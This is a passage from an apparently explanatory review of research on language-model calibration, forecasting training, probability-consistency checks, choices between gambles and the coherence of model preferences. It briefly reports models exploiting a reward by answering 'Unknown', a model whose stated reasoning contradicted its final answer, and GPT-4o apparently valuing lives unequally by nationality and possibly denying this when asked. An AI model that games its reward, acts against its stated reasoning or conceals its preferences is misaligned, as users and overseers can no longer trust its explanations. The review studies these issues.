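Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a reasoning model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, gave a probability, and received the negative of its Brier score as the reward. It saw the questions in date order, and only once each so that it couldn't memorise the outcomes.

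At first, GRPO, the usual reinforcement learning method, made the model very overconfident, even though the Brier reward favoured honest probabilities. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a question from each of that question's rewards, then divides by their standard deviation. The division is harmless in many mathematics problems but distorts a Brier reward.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 90% in one attempt and 100% in another. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.01 and 0, so the 100% forecast scores 0.01 higher. If it doesn't, the rewards are −0.81 and −1, so the 100% forecast scores 0.19 lower. On average, the 100% forecast scores 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 lower, so the model should learn to say 90%. But after GRPO's division, the 0.01 gain counts as much as the 0.19 loss. The 100% forecast scores higher nine times out of ten, so the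 model learns to say 100%.

With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme. But the model then sometimes switched to Chinese mid-sentence or wrote gibberish, which Turtel and colleagues reduced with penalties.

They got their best result by using a related method, adding 100,000 computer-generated questions, and combining seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the trained model's Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for o1, a much larger OpenAI reasoning model released in 2024. Its calibration error was 0.062, compared with 0.089 before training and 0.093 for o1. Polymarket's prices were better on both measures, at 0.151 and 0.043.

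Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on questions without fixed options, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Wrong reasoning gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time, and the reward then reinforces it, but it is much less likely to produce the correct name, Yulia Svyrydenko. Language models wrote the questions from about 248,000 news articles, and the researchers kept 52,183 questions after strict filtering. They needed the filtering because over 40% of the selected questions gave away their own answers, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

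Chandak and colleagues began with the reasoning model Qwen3-8B and found that rewarding accuracy alone again ruined its calibration. The RLCR reward fixed this, but the model then answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because an unlikely guess added very little to its reward. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving that guess with 10% confidence scores 0.1² = 0.01 on average, compared with 0 for "Unknown". The researchers therefore added another point for a right answer, which raises the average score to 0.11 and still makes 10% the best confidence to state. "Unknown" answers dropped to about 4%, and accuracy and the Brier-based score on the validation questions were at least as good as with either simpler reward.

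In one of their examples, the question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records on its exchange visitor programme. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with 95% confidence, because the articles it had read described an earlier demand from her. Midway through training, it gave the same answer with 70% confidence. By the end, it took into account that the question's background referred to the secretary of state, and it correctly answered Marco Rubio with 70% confidence.

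The trained model, OpenForecaster, got a better Brier-based score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 held-out questions. Its calibration also improved on a factual quiz and two sets of exam questions unrelated to forecasting, which is consistent with the RLCR results.

Forecasting skill transferred less easily between types of question. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, training only on yes-or-no questions hardly improved open-ended forecasts, and training only on open-ended questions didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts. Chandak and colleagues therefore included 2,000 yes-or-no questions in OpenForecaster's training.

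### How to check forecasts against each other

A Brier score compares each forecast with its outcome, which may be years away. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) instead compare a model's forecasts with one another, so they can test the model before the outcomes are known. They ask about related events in separate conversations and check whether the answers are consistent.

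They use ten checks. In the negation check, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. In the paraphrase check, two wordings of a question should get the same probability. In the consequence check, if one event implies another, it can't be more likely. If winning the final implies reaching it, a team can't have a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of reaching the final. The conditional check requires that

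P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

If there is a 50% chance that a bill passes, and a 40% chance that a court strikes it down if it passes, there should be a 20% chance that both happen.

Real forecasts are never perfectly consistent, so the researchers need to measure how bad a violation is. Their main measure is the risk-free profit a trader could make from a Dutch book. A bookmaker who never changed his prices could lose without limit, so they assume one who adjusts his prices as people trade. When a trader moves the price of an event from p to p′, she gains ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. A negative gain is a loss.

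Take the model that gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. A trader moves both prices to 50%. If it rains, she loses on the first and gains on the second:

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041.

If it stays dry, the two amounts swap and she makes the same profit, so the violation is 0.041. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. The measure is stricter near certainty. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but the violation is about 0.057, because mistaking an 11% risk for a 1% risk is worse than mistaking 50% for 40%.

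A second measure, called frequentist, is how far the model's forecasts are from any that an imagined forecaster would be likely to give. This forecaster simulates the future many times and counts how often each event happens, so the resulting probabilities differ a little from the true ones by chance.

Reasoning models did badly when Paleka and colleagues ran the tests in 2024. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks on the profit measure. It failed 27% of consequence checks, which are easier because they only require one number not to exceed another. So a model that was excellent at competition mathematics often broke a simple rule of probability. It answered each question in a separate conversation, so it could not compare its answers.

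By 2026 such errors seem to be much less common. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that leading models rarely fail the basic checks outright when they work as research agents. These agents read dozens of web pages for each forecast, and their models have had many kinds of training since o1-mini, so we can't attribute the improvement to any single cause.

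### Do consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues found that the more consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between average consistency violations and Brier scores was 0.62 on the profit measure and 0.85 on the frequentist measure. On questions generated from news articles, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.66.

The strength of the link depends heavily on the check. Correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 for the conditional check. For the negation check, they were 0.60 and 0.67 on the website questions but −0.36 and −0.13 on the news questions, where models that did better on this check were, if anything, slightly worse forecasters. Part of the overall link also comes from stronger models doing better at most things. Error rates on a general exam unrelated to forecasting correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55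 and 0.38.

FutureSearch reports a similar result for nine agents built on 2026 models. Its measure includes inconsistencies that break no law of probability. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. This implies that if Russia invades another European country, it will very probably invade Austria. A reviewing model adjusted forecasts on 1,430 questions to repair such problems. Agents whose forecasts needed smaller repairs were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But recognising that Austria is an unlikely target takes knowledge of the world, so the reviewing model may have made larger changes to some forecasts simply because they were wrong, in which case the measure would partly reflect accuracy itself.

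Making a model's forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that collects a model's forecasts for related events, treats them as market prices, and replaces them with the prices that a trader exploiting their inconsistencies would move them to. This reduced violations of the consistency check the system used, but didn't reliably improve its results on other checks or its Brier score, a measure of accuracy. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy because a model that assigns 50% to every event passes both the negation and paraphrase checks without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

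### Consistency that nobody rewarded

Chandak and colleagues ran these checks on Qwen3-8B before and after its forecasting training, with thinking mode on both times and questions about events up to 2028. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing transfer, because it compares the same model before and after training. The training scored each forecast separately. Each training question generated from the news came from a different article, so the model would rarely have seen questions about both an event and its opposite.

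Violations fell by 15% overall on the profit measure and by 4% on the frequentist one. The paper's main text still gives drops of 44% and 19%, which come from its first version, but the revised table has the smaller figures. Results varied a lot between checks. On the profit measure, average violations fell from 0.030 to 0.020 for paraphrases and from 0.010 to 0.003 for consequences. Negation violations rose by 46% on the profit measure and by 37% on the frequentist one.

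Training on forecasts made the model worse at following the simplest law of probability, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The 60–60 forecast breaks this law. A Brier penalty on both the event and its opposite would favour forecasts that follow it, but the model rarely received a penalty on both.

The training may even have made the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite less consistent. OpenForecaster was right on only 33% of the open-ended test questions, so training it to be calibrated teaches it to state low confidence most of the time. If it also does this on yes-or-no questions, it may give 45% to an event and 30% to its opposite, where before training it would have given 60% and 40%. Two wordings of the same question would still get similar probabilities, because both would fall. This explanation fits the pattern of results, but it is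 only a guess. One could test it by checking whether the trained model's probabilities for an event and its opposite usually add up to less than 100%.

The improvement on paraphrases may also be smaller than it looks. On the profit measure, giving 90% and 80% to two wordings of the same question counts as a violation of about 0.020, while giving them 60% and 50% counts as about 0.010. A model can therefore halve its violations by giving less extreme probabilities, even if its answers still differ by ten points.

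Only this one model has both scores, and a 4% drop might not recur in a second training run. The evidence that training improves calibration is much stronger. Damani and colleagues found large improvements on unfamiliar questions after two kinds of training, and Chandak and colleagues found improvements on three more sets of questions. Better calibration seems to carry over to new subjects quite easily. Coherence between related beliefs improved in some respects and got worse in another.

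### Learning to randomise and learning to update

"Calibration" can also mean the ability to pick things at random in the right proportions. A language model asked for random numbers from 1 to 10 tends to give a few of them far too often. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) taught this skill to 12 models from four families, using SFT on requests for one random number from a stated distribution, such as a bell curve with a given centre and width.

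The training covered 24 types of distribution. On 12 other types, the typical distance between the models' numbers and the correct distribution fell by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers when asked to name a random city or animal, although the training contained only numbers. Some models became worse at arithmetic word problems.

This is impressive transfer from mathematics to ordinary language, but it doesn't concern what a model believes. If a model is told that the chance of rain is 70%, such training could help it write "rain" in 70 of 100 imaginary weather reports. It wouldn't help the model work out that 70% is the right figure, or see that the chance of no rain must then be 30%. If the added randomness spread to questions about values, the model would become less decisive, and so less consistent by the simplest definition.

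Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a Bayesian model, which is more relevant to coherence, and the benefits carried over to new tasks. But updating well on evidence doesn't guarantee that a model's probabilities are coherent at any one moment. After seeing dark clouds, a model might correctly raise its probability of rain from 40% to 70%, yet still give a 60% probability of no rain when asked separately.

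### Forecasts without choices

None of these experiments on confidence and forecasting measured preferences. Turtel and colleagues' simulated trading comes closest. They converted each forecast into a one-share bet against the Polymarket price, and their trained model made $52 across the test questions, compared with $39 for o1. But a fixed rule chose the bets, buying a share whenever the model's probability was above the market price and betting against the event whenever it was below. The profit shows that the probabilities contained useful information. The experiment didn't test whether the model would have made the same bets itself, or whether its choices among them would have been consistent.

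Chandak and colleagues suggest using better-calibrated probabilities to replace any answer with "I do not know" when the stated probability is below 10%. Here too, a person picks the threshold and a program applies it. Paleka and colleagues mention choices only as future work. They point out that a trader could exploit a model with circular preferences just as she exploits inconsistent forecasts, so similar tests should be possible. Those tests would require the model to make the choices itself.

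## Do models trained for mathematical reasoning choose more consistently between gambles?

Reasoning models choose more consistently between gambles than conversational models do, at least when the payoffs are in dollars and the prompt states the odds. They seem to do this mainly by calculating each gamble's expected value before they answer. It is harder to tell whether this habit comes from training in mathematics. The calculation also helps much less when a question doesn't supply the numbers.

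### Three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues put three pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States.

| Pair | First option | Second option | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | a sure $3,500 | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

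They also turned the gains into losses, so that the second pair became an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500. They swapped the order of the options, and asked for an answer alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble and left the model to estimate the odds. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every one ten times.

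The researchers then compared each model with an imaginary agent that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 means the model's choices rise and fall exactly with the agent's. Three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations between 0.86 and 1, while four leading conversational models were below 0.5 and people were at 0.14. People probably scored so low because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

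A person can choose consistently without always picking the option with the higher expected value. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the payoff. In the second pair, the gamble gives her an expected utility of 0.8 × √5,000 ≈ 56.6 and the sure $3,500 gives her √3,500 ≈ 59.2, so she takes the sure money. She satisfies all four axioms, but her choice counts against her in this comparison because the gamble has the higher expected value.

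The study's measure of "frame consistency" has the same problem. It compares how often a model picks a gamble over gains with how often it rejects the matching gamble over losses. A cautious person might accept the sure $3,500 and also rather lose $3,500 for certain than risk losing $5,000. A single utility function can produce both choices. But she never picks the gamble in either version, so the gap is |0 − (1 − 0)| = 1 and her score is zero, the worst possible. Her choices needn't mirror each other, because winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes, whereas a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate describe the same one.

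Swapping the order of the options is a fairer test of consistency, because the order shouldn't matter to anyone. The swap had almost no effect on the choices of the leading reasoning models but a large effect on those of the conversational models. This is the study's best evidence that reasoning models are more consistent, and not merely less cautious.

When the prompts listed past payoffs instead of stating the odds, the leading reasoning models changed their choices only moderately, while the conversational models moved much further from expected value. But most of the smaller, openly available reasoning models also changed their choices a lot. If these smaller models had a general habit of choosing consistently, it depended a good deal on how the prompt presented the odds.

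### Is mathematics the cause?

Ge and colleagues argue that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference between the two groups. Their main evidence comes from three pairs of siblings. To compare them, they fitted a formula to each model's choices, in which the chance of picking the first gamble is

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

Here Δ is the first gamble's utility minus the second's, and β is how sensitive the model is to that difference. If Δ is 0.01, a model with a sensitivity of 57 picks the better gamble 64% of the time, and a model with a sensitivity of 1,000 picks it more than 99.9% of the time. A model with a sensitivity of 0.01 chooses almost at random. The table gives the fitted sensitivities, which the researchers capped at 1,000.

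| Model | Stated odds, gains | Stated odds, losses | Past payoffs, gains | Past payoffs, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 403 | 7 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 56 | 0.01 | 17 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 726 | 1,000 | 668 | 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | 215 | 121 | 4.8 | 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B Think | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |

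When the prompt states the odds, the reasoning sibling is far more sensitive than the conversational one in all three pairs. When the prompt lists past payoffs instead, Qwen2.5-Math does about as badly as the conversational models. Of the three reasoning siblings, it had the most purely mathematical special training. That training apparently helped it compare gambles when the prompt gave the probabilities, but hardly helped when it had to work them out from past results.

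Only large differences in this table mean much, because three pairs of gambles are too few to estimate the formula's parameters reliably. For example, GPT-5.1's fitted value for attitude to risk is 0.87, which is outside its reported confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35.

A low sensitivity also doesn't show that a model chose at random. The formula ignores the order of the options, so a model that always answers "A" looks the same as one that chooses at random, because both pick each gamble half the time overall. This kind of order effect was probably common. When given identical prompts, the leading conversational models repeated their answers nearly as reliably as the reasoning models, but their answers changed when the order did, so reducing randomness alone wouldn't make them consistent.

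Researchers can examine the Olmo models more closely by testing versions from each stage of their training. With stated odds, the smaller Think model already had sensitivities of 1,000 and 509 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the larger one was at 1,000 for both, which left little room for preference training and reinforcement learning to improve them. Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of either later stage and suggest that the sibling models may diverge during SFT. One exception is that, with past payoffs, preference training raised the smaller Think model's sensitivities from 22 and 11 after SFT to 1,000 and 824. Reinforcement learning still made no clear difference.

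So if training in mathematics is responsible for the benefit, the model gained it mostly by imitating worked solutions. This makes it harder to attribute the benefit to the mathematics itself, since a student model can also pick up its teacher model's values from solutions that never mention them.

A bigger complication is that the developers started SFT for the smaller Instruct model from the Think model after its own SFT, rather than from the base model. Instruct had therefore already been trained on the same worked solutions in mathematics as Think, but it still ended up in the conversational group. Either its later training on short, direct answers erased the benefit, or the benefit depends on writing out the working, which Instruct had learned not to do.

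The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Its prompts asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a conversational model would usually choose before writing any mathematics. This may be why asking for a mathematical explanation often left models further from expected value than asking for a single sentence did. The study lacks a test in which the conversational models calculate before choosing.

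### Thinking on and off

Tak and colleagues compared small Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. They tested the four axioms by measuring the share of cases in which a model's choices complied, such as the share of triples without a cycle. The models complied more often with thinking on, and Think models also did better than their conversational counterparts.

A model can pass the continuity and independence tests with arithmetic alone, because its instructions are to maximise its money. It has to work out, for example, that 0.55 × $30 + 0.45 × $10 = $21, which is more than $20.

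Another of their tasks gave the model no goal. The model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with an expected value 5% to 15% above or below that sum. With thinking off, models often chose the gamble about as frequently when it was worth less than the sure sum as when it was worth more. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble as soon as the gamble was worth more, so it was following expected value without being told to.

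Thinking can't have produced this improvement by reducing random sampling, because Tak and colleagues made the models always output the most probable next piece of text.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer, though. When offered a choice between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B wrote at length about whether an AI can prefer anything, given that it can't receive money. Its reasoning settled on "Indifferent", but its final answer was "B", the $30.

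Some odd behaviour also persisted with thinking. In one task, the model chooses between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mixture, and wins $30 if it draws a red ball. Most models picked the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people do. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion and usually regard it as a departure from expected utility.

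Choosing the known urn when the prize is for a red ball isn't inconsistent by itself, because a model might assign a lower probability to red in the unknown urn. To expose a contradiction, the researchers would also have to offer the prize for a black ball. A model that still chose the known urn would be treating red and black as each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, so its probabilities would add up to less than 100%. Tak and colleagues found that one conversational model, Olmo-3-7B Instruct, seemed neutral between the urns because it was mostly following the order of the options.

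The selling prices are a more serious problem. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, for the lowest price at which it would sell small items such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for them. On average it would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89. A trader could repeatedly buy an item from it and sell it back at those prices, making $2.72 each time. People usually make the opposite mistake and ask too much for what they own. They miss some good trades as a result, but a trader can't keep taking their money this way.

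Tak and colleagues tested whether the model assumed that a seller wants to get rid of things. They told it that the item was an unexpected gift and that somebody else had asked to buy it, but its average selling price was then only $4.13. They suggest that models trained to be helpful may fall back on what seems a fair price. The same small model compared gambles almost perfectly, but it was open to a money pump over a mug, which didn't come with numbers to multiply as the gambles did.

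### Picking one gamble and pricing the other higher

A model can rank gambles one way when asked to choose between them and another way when asked to price them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often do this. For example, someone offered an 80% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $40, each worth $8 on average, may choose the safer gamble but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one.

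An experiment in 2026 looked for such reversals in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5, using 28 pairs of gambles. Each model made its choices and set its prices in separate conversations, ten times each, at both its lowest and its highest reasoning setting. Let c be the share of choices that went to the safer gamble, and v the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble had the higher price, with ties counting as half. The rate of inconsistency is then

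c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

This fell from an average of 48.4% across the four models at the lowest setting to 30.7% at the highest. Every model improved, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least, but all remained far from consistent.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from less randomness. A model that answers at random has c = v = 0.5, so the formula gives a disagreement rate of 50%, even though its choices and prices don't favor different gambles. For any given c and v, the lowest possible disagreement rate is |c − v|, which is zero for the random model. Any disagreement above this minimum comes from answers varying between repeats. The minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest setting and 27.1% at the highest, while the part due to variation fell from 14.2 percentage points to 3.6.

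Of the 17.7-point improvement, about 10.6 points came from less variation and 7.1 from choices and prices moving closer together. Much of the apparent gain in consistency was therefore a reduction in noise, which also lowers the rate of cycles without changing the underlying ranking. Most of the remaining inconsistency was systematic. At the highest setting, 25.4 of the 30.7 points came from models choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher, as people do.

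Careful calculation could itself have produced part of the remaining inconsistency, because some of the 28 pairs had nearly equal expected values. Suppose a model calculates that both gambles are worth $8, prices both at $8, and always chooses the safer one to break the tie. Its answers don't contradict each other, but c = 1 and v = 0.5, so the formula gives 50%, all of it in the human direction. Pairs in which one gamble was simply better than the other caused few reversals.

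### Acting on one's own probabilities

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether six small open models act on the probabilities they state. In one of their cases, a 27-year-old student has passed none of his first nine courses. The researchers first asked for the probability that he would drop out. In a new conversation, they asked for the probability again, along with a decision about whether to offer him support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000. Support is therefore the better choice when

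1,000p ≥ 100(1 − p),

that is, when p is at least 9.1%. A model that gives a 20% chance of dropping out and offers no support contradicts itself.

When they answered directly, the models did this in a quarter to a half of their decisions, even though they gave the probability and the decision in the same reply. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Mentioning costs also changed the probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although the evidence about the student was the same.

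Three of the larger models contradicted themselves much less often when asked to write out a calculation, in only 5% to 8% of decisions. They had received no training for this task between the two tests. This again suggests that most of the benefit comes from working out the answer, at least in a model that can already do the arithmetic.

Yamin and colleagues then used SFT to teach the models the rule. Each target answer combined the model's own original probability with the decision that followed from it. Models that learned to answer directly improved everywhere, and almost all of the improvement carried over to subjects they hadn't seen, for example from education to finance. It carried over less well to new ways of describing the costs. When the test framed the decision in a way the training hadn't, such as a bet or a trade, the models still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases.

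The models practised the right decision rule on thousands of examples, but they still often failed to apply it when the same costs appeared in an unfamiliar form. Training in algebra teaches the rule much less directly, so we should expect it to help less, unless the model also writes out its working. Even that doesn't fully solve the problem, because three of the models that had learned to write out the calculation did worse on entirely new descriptions of costs than they had with a simple request to reason step by step.

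Larger models do better, but they aren't perfect either. In an earlier study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations, using cases of heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They checked whether the stated probability included all the relevant information the model used in its diagnosis. This check doesn't require assumptions about how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a model gives patients in two groups a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If more patients in the first group turn out to have it, the model's diagnoses reflected relevant information that its 30% left out.

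All 16 combinations of model and illness failed the strict version of this test, though mostly by a small margin. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 6.2% at its minimal setting. The uncertainty around both figures is much larger than the gap between them, so these results don't show that more reasoning helped. The reduction was 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout, the only conversational model of the three.

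Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were coherent with one another. For example, a patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks for each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. Models that did well at acting on their probabilities didn't necessarily give coherent ones. Coherent beliefs and coherent decisions therefore seem to be separate in practice as well as in theory.

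*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about whether to take on contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success they had stated. All the models were risk-averse, so they would have seemed less rational if compared with an agent that maximises its average payoff.

### Training on economics

The studies so far mostly compare finished models, but Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a training experiment in *Reasoning Like an Economist*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had been trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions and was already strong at mathematics. They collected 2,100 problems of the kinds that models found hardest, including game theory, logic and common human decision biases, and kept 300 for testing. A larger model solved 868 of the other 1,800 correctly, and they used those solutions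 for supervised fine-tuning. They then ran reinforcement learning on the training problems, rewarding correct answers in the right format.

The model initially scored only 48% on the 300 test problems, even though it had already had extensive training in mathematical reasoning. Its score rose to 60% after SFT and to 62% after reinforcement learning. (The paper reports 63%, but its count of 186 correct answers works out to 62%.)

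The researchers then had the model, which had not been trained to play games, play ten games against itself, 20 times each. They counted how often it reached a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only their own move. The rate rose from 59% to 69%. About three-quarters of the gain came from two games, and the model got worse at two others. In ten other games against GPT-4o-mini, its win rate rose from 49% to 56%, but with only ten rounds of each game, that difference could easily be luck.

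Training on economics problems probably carries over to some games, but the test was similar to the training. Many of the training problems involved finding the equilibrium of a game, and the experiment tested whether the model would choose the equilibrium when playing one. The experiment didn't test whether the model's own preferences were consistent, because the games supplied the payoffs.

The study also illustrates why economic rationality shouldn't be confused with good values. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium. The original model reached it in 19 of 20 games and the trained model in all 20, which the study counts as an improvement.

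### When nobody states the stakes

If only the average payoff matters, the best choice between gambles in dollars can be calculated. A model trained on mathematics may treat the choice as an exercise and solve it, which would explain why several reasoning models from different companies make nearly the same choices. We would then learn little from these choices about what the models would prefer when a question has no numbers, or when someone has to decide how much each outcome matters.

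Medical decisions come closer to this. A prompt may give a patient's symptoms but not how much worse it is to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm. If a model diagnoses the illness whenever it thinks the chance is at least 10%, it acts as though a missed illness were nine times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred such ratios in a similar way from the choices of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, which could also decline to make a diagnosis. They then asked the models to state their ratios.

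Many of the models' decisions fit a single weighting of the possible mistakes reasonably well, so they were somewhat consistent even though nobody had specified how bad each mistake was. But all the models struggled to describe the weighting that best explained their own decisions, and to adopt a different one when the prompt told them to. A model that can calculate an expected loss perfectly may therefore still weigh mistakes differently from how its explanation describes, and a user wouldn't discover this by reading the explanation.

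The prompt can also change which option a model chooses without changing its calculation. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it was morally better to save one life for certain, or to take an action with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The second option always saves at least three people. When told to act as if it were afraid, the model correctly calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average, but still chose to save one. When told to act as if it were angry, it made the same calculation and chose the second option.

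## Do models have coherent preferences over outcomes, and does reasoning improve them?

A model can evaluate a gamble in dollars by multiplying the numbers it is given. Choosing between receiving a kayak and cutting global poverty involves no such numbers, so any consistency has to come from how much the model values each outcome. Larger models' answers to such questions mostly fit a single ranking, but the fit is worse when researchers make small changes to the outcomes. Reasoning before answering usually improves the fit, although the published scores may overstate the improvement. The main studies compare models that are already trained instead of training one on mathematics, so they provide more evidence about the effects of size and reasoning than about the effects of training.

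### From choices to a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They gave pairs of these to 23 language models, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, usually repeating each prompt ten times. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, they began with a random selection, then added pairs where the preference looked close or where an outcome had rarely been tested.

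Next they fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, to each language model's choices. It assumes that the value of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Outcome x has an average value μx and a spread σx, its values follow a bell curve, and the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

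where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the fall in poverty has an average value of 1.2 and a spread of 0.6, while the kayak has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The averages differ by 1.0, and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, the language model should choose the fall in poverty over the kayak about 84% of the time. If the averages were equal, it should choose each half the time, whatever the spreads. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best match all the observed choices.

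Under this formula, a model's usual choices follow the ranking of the averages. If its real choices were badly circular, no set of averages would predict them well. Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested whether the fitted averages predicted each model's usual choice on pairs left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

### Larger models, fewer cycles

More capable models were also much less likely to have cyclic preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, the chance of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas random choices would produce one 25% of the time. The larger models were more decisive, so some of the fall may just reflect less randomness.

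Cycles are also rare because the outcomes differ so much in value, from an asteroid devastating the Earth to the model receiving $10. A model that can tell disasters from gifts will order many sets of three outcomes consistently, so cycles could be much more common among outcomes of similar value than the overall rate suggests.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities of gambles matched their expected utilities. They fitted a utility to each gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as they did for other outcomes, and compared it with the average utility of the gamble's possible payoffs. If $100 has a utility of 0.4 and $0 has −0.6, this gamble should have a utility of about −0.1. The gap between the two figures was smaller in more capable models.

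The same happened when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the value a model places on a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election should be about the average of the values it places on victories by the individual Democratic candidates, weighted by how likely it thinks each victory is. The gap between the two values tended to be smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects (correlation −0.68).

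This test assumes that when a language model gives mixed answers about two outcomes, it values them about equally. The Thurstonian model uses this assumption to estimate the distances between utilities, because choices between guaranteed outcomes determine only a ranking. But someone might waver between two holidays because she knows little about either, and still have perfectly consistent attitudes to risk. A language model whose answers were mixed for the same reason could fail the test without contradicting itself.

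All these trends compare coherence with general capability. Larger models are better at mathematics, but they are also better at most other things, so the trends are not evidence that mathematical training makes preferences coherent. The trends may also arise partly because small models have trouble matching the letters "A" and "B" to the right options, which would lower their scores on both multiple-choice exams and tests of their preferences. The paper's list of chat models includes GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but no reasoning models.

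Coherent preferences can also be objectionable. To compare how much a model values different people's lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives and a and b can differ between countries. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as N American lives when ln(N) = 2.3, which makes N about 10. This is roughly the exchange rate they found for GPT-4o. The model may deny such a preference when someone asks about it directly, and the researchers went on to test whether retraining could change a model's values.

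### Ladders of outcomes

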